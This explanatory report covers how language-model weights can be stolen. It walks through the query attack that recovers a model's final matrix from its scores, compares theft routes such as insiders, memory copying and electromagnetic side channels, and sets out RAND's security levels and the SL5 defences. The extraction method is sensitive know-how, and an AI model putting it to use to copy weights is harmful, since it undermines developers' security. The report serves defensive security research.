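An attacker can also recover some weights exactly just by asking a model questions. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this with commercial models from OpenAI. They targeted the last matrix, E, which turns a list of d numbers, h, into a score for every token the model could produce next:

z = E·h.

In Llama 3.2 1B, 2,048 numbers determine 128,256 scores, so every possible z is a mixture of the 2,048 columns of E. An attacker who collects more than d sets of scores can find d by counting the independent directions they contain, and can then work out the columns.

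Suppose a model has three tokens and d is 1. If two questions produce the scores (2, 4, 6) and (5, 10, 15), both are multiples of (1, 2, 3), so E must be (1, 2, 3) times some unknown factor. The factor doesn't affect the answers, because doubling E and halving h gives the same scores. With a larger d, the unknown factor becomes a d × d matrix that mixes E's columns.

The attack recovered the whole matrix for two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and showed that d was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. For gpt-3.5-turbo, Carlini and colleagues recovered d exactly and estimated that recovering the matrix would cost less than $2,000. Commercial interfaces revealed probabilities for only a few tokens, but they also let users raise the scores of chosen tokens, so that those tokens' probabilities were revealed too. After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed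 their interfaces to make it harder.

This is far more than any side channel has recovered from a language model. The matching matrix in Llama 3.2 1B has about 263 million entries, a fifth of the model. The share shrinks as models grow, to about 1.5% in a 70-billion-weight Llama model, where d is 8,192. The method recovers only the last layer, because earlier layers contain non-linear steps. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) describes this matrix as one of several "isolated components" that researchers have stolen. RAND's experts disagreed about whether queries could ever yield a full model, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

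The result is also of limited use for an electromagnetic attack. In models that use the same embedding table for input and output, a query attack would recover the table, but only with its columns mixed in an unknown way. The attacker still wouldn't know the exact numbers entering the first layer, which correlation power analysis requires.

| Method | Access needed | What it yields | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
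| Stolen credentials | A login or token that covers the weights | Complete weights | Common in thefts of other data |
| Insiders and trusted recipients | Authorised access | Complete weights | Leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model |
| Software intrusion | A flaw in a system that leads to the weights | Complete weights | Common in thefts of other data |
| Queries | A customer account | The last matrix, or a trained substitute | Experiments on commercial models; US allegations of large-scale distillation |
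| Copying GPU memory | A program on the same GPU | Complete weights | Experiments |
| Electromagnetic measurement | A probe or antenna near the GPU | Early layers of small image networks; isolated language-model weights | Experiments |
| Timing and power readings | A program on the same machine | Architecture, model name or answer length | Experiments |

### Where side channels fall in RAND's security levels

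RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Measures in RAND's overview that bear on GPU leakage |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | None |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | None |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing; protection against the simplest emission attacks; hardware limits on output speed |
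| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Added noise, time delays and similar measures; constant response time; a completely isolated network |

A company that has not yet protected its passwords and guarded against insiders therefore has more urgent work than shielding its GPUs. RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two security levels but not on the last two. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is valuable, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production.

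RAND also attaches conditions to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer of Claude, lists three:

- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- The weights' encryption key is generated and stored inside the TEE.
- The code in the TEE is fixed in advance, audited and signed.

Current confidential GPUs have trouble meeting the first condition because of the CPUs they rely on, so turning on confidential mode is not enough to reach SL4 if an attacker can get at the server.

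### What later work on SL5 has added

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force released *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for the highest level. The requirements assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so it starts with buildings and chips, which take years to prepare.

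The draft keeps weights in a Weight Enclave, an isolated network inside a single shielded facility. Metal shielding blocks radio signals, and dedicated power equipment stops an outsider from analysing the power line. The racks that process the weights have their own shielding. These measures are meant to counter an antenna like the one in *Kraken*. Against a probe inside the building, Thiergart and colleagues rely on guards, a rule that two authorised people must always be present, and chips that detect tampering and may erase their data. They have not decided how much the shielded racks must weaken a signal.

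A hardware speed limit on outgoing data is meant to make theft too slow to be practical even if every other defence fails. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a speed, but making the theft of a 140 GB model take a year would require a limit of about 4.4 KB per second. At four bytes per token, that allows about 1,100 tokens per second for all users together. For a 2 TB model, the same one-year target allows about 16,000 tokens per second. The method therefore suits large models with few users, and Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls where the output isn't much smaller than the model. Some of RAND's experts called such limits incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective. A network limit also doesn't prevent leaks through electromagnetic radiation.

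According to the draft, memory isolation and code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a TEE in the CPU, whereas SL5 requires the GPU to enforce both itself. Current chips also can't stop someone from combining permitted operations in a way that leaks the weights. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses both problems by not trusting the CPU and by checking the order of operations.

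RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights applies the same five-level approach to a developer's know-how. Unlike weights, know-how can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A side channel that reveals only a model's architecture may therefore be a greater threat to know-how than to weights, though an employee who talks too freely would probably reveal more.

### What developers say and do

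OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) proposed six security measures, beginning with trusted computing for AI chips. OpenAI wanted GPUs to prove that they are genuine, and weights to stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. It also wanted each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt weights for particular chips. OpenAI warned that the technology was new and its success "far from given".

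NVIDIA's current design only partly meets these goals, because the weights are readable inside the CPU before they go to the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this arrangement two TEEs. They also describe a single-TEE design, in which only the GPU can use the decryption key and the CPU passes on data it can't read. The Intel key stolen in TEE.fail wouldn't help an attacker against this design, because the owner would rely on the GPU's report alone.

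These documents describe goals and designs, so they aren't evidence that either company's models run this way. The practical measures OpenAI has described are more conventional. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists identity checks, restricted permissions and protected storage for passwords and keys, which address more common kinds of theft. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, mentions the company's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements" for hardware. The 2026 SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from security staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but states that this doesn't imply endorsement.

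Developers also use confidential computing for a separate goal, protecting users' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a system can protect the data, the model or both. A developer that hides its weights from a cloud provider can still read customers' prompts, and a service that keeps prompts from its own staff may still let them copy the weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, reports that Google and Meta already run services like Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Side channels threaten users' privacy more than they threaten the weights, because even a rough estimate of an answer's length can reveal something about a conversation.

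### Four places to run a model

**If the attacker owns the device**, the most likely side channel is electromagnetic radiation measured with a probe next to the chip, as in *BarraCUDA*. Recording an unencrypted link between CPU and GPU, as in *Hermes Attack*, is easier and yields exact weights. If the device can have a confidential GPU, that link would be encrypted, but the owner could still attack the CPU's memory with an interposer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list deployment on customers' premises as a use for confidential computing, but its threat model excludes physical attacks, and that exclusion matters most there.

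On a shared cloud GPU, the most likely side channel is timing. It works even across MIG partitions, as in *PAGE404*, but only identifies the model. The greater danger to weights is a memory attack like *GPUBreach*. Turning on confidential mode removes most of these attacks because it ends the sharing, at least in the modes NVIDIA had released by August 2025. A developer could get much of the same benefit by renting a whole ordinary GPU, but would still have to trust the operator.

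On a **rented dedicated server**, the main threat is the operator. The operator's most likely side channel is a log of transfers and GPU programs, but on an ordinary server they can copy the weights directly. A confidential GPU helps most in this setting because it forces the operator to attack the hardware or its attestation.

**The developer's own data centre.** Outsiders can't normally get a probe near the GPUs, so the most likely side channel is probably the power and temperature readings available to someone who has already broken into the network. Those readings reveal at most the model's architecture, and the intruder would do better to look for passwords or a copy of the weights. A confidential GPU would keep the weights from someone who controls only the host, including a rogue administrator. It would not stop an employee who can approve new software for the TEE, because that employee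 could approve a program that exports the weights. The SL5 draft therefore requires two people to authorise sensitive operations on weights, and requires all code in the Weight Enclave to be signed.
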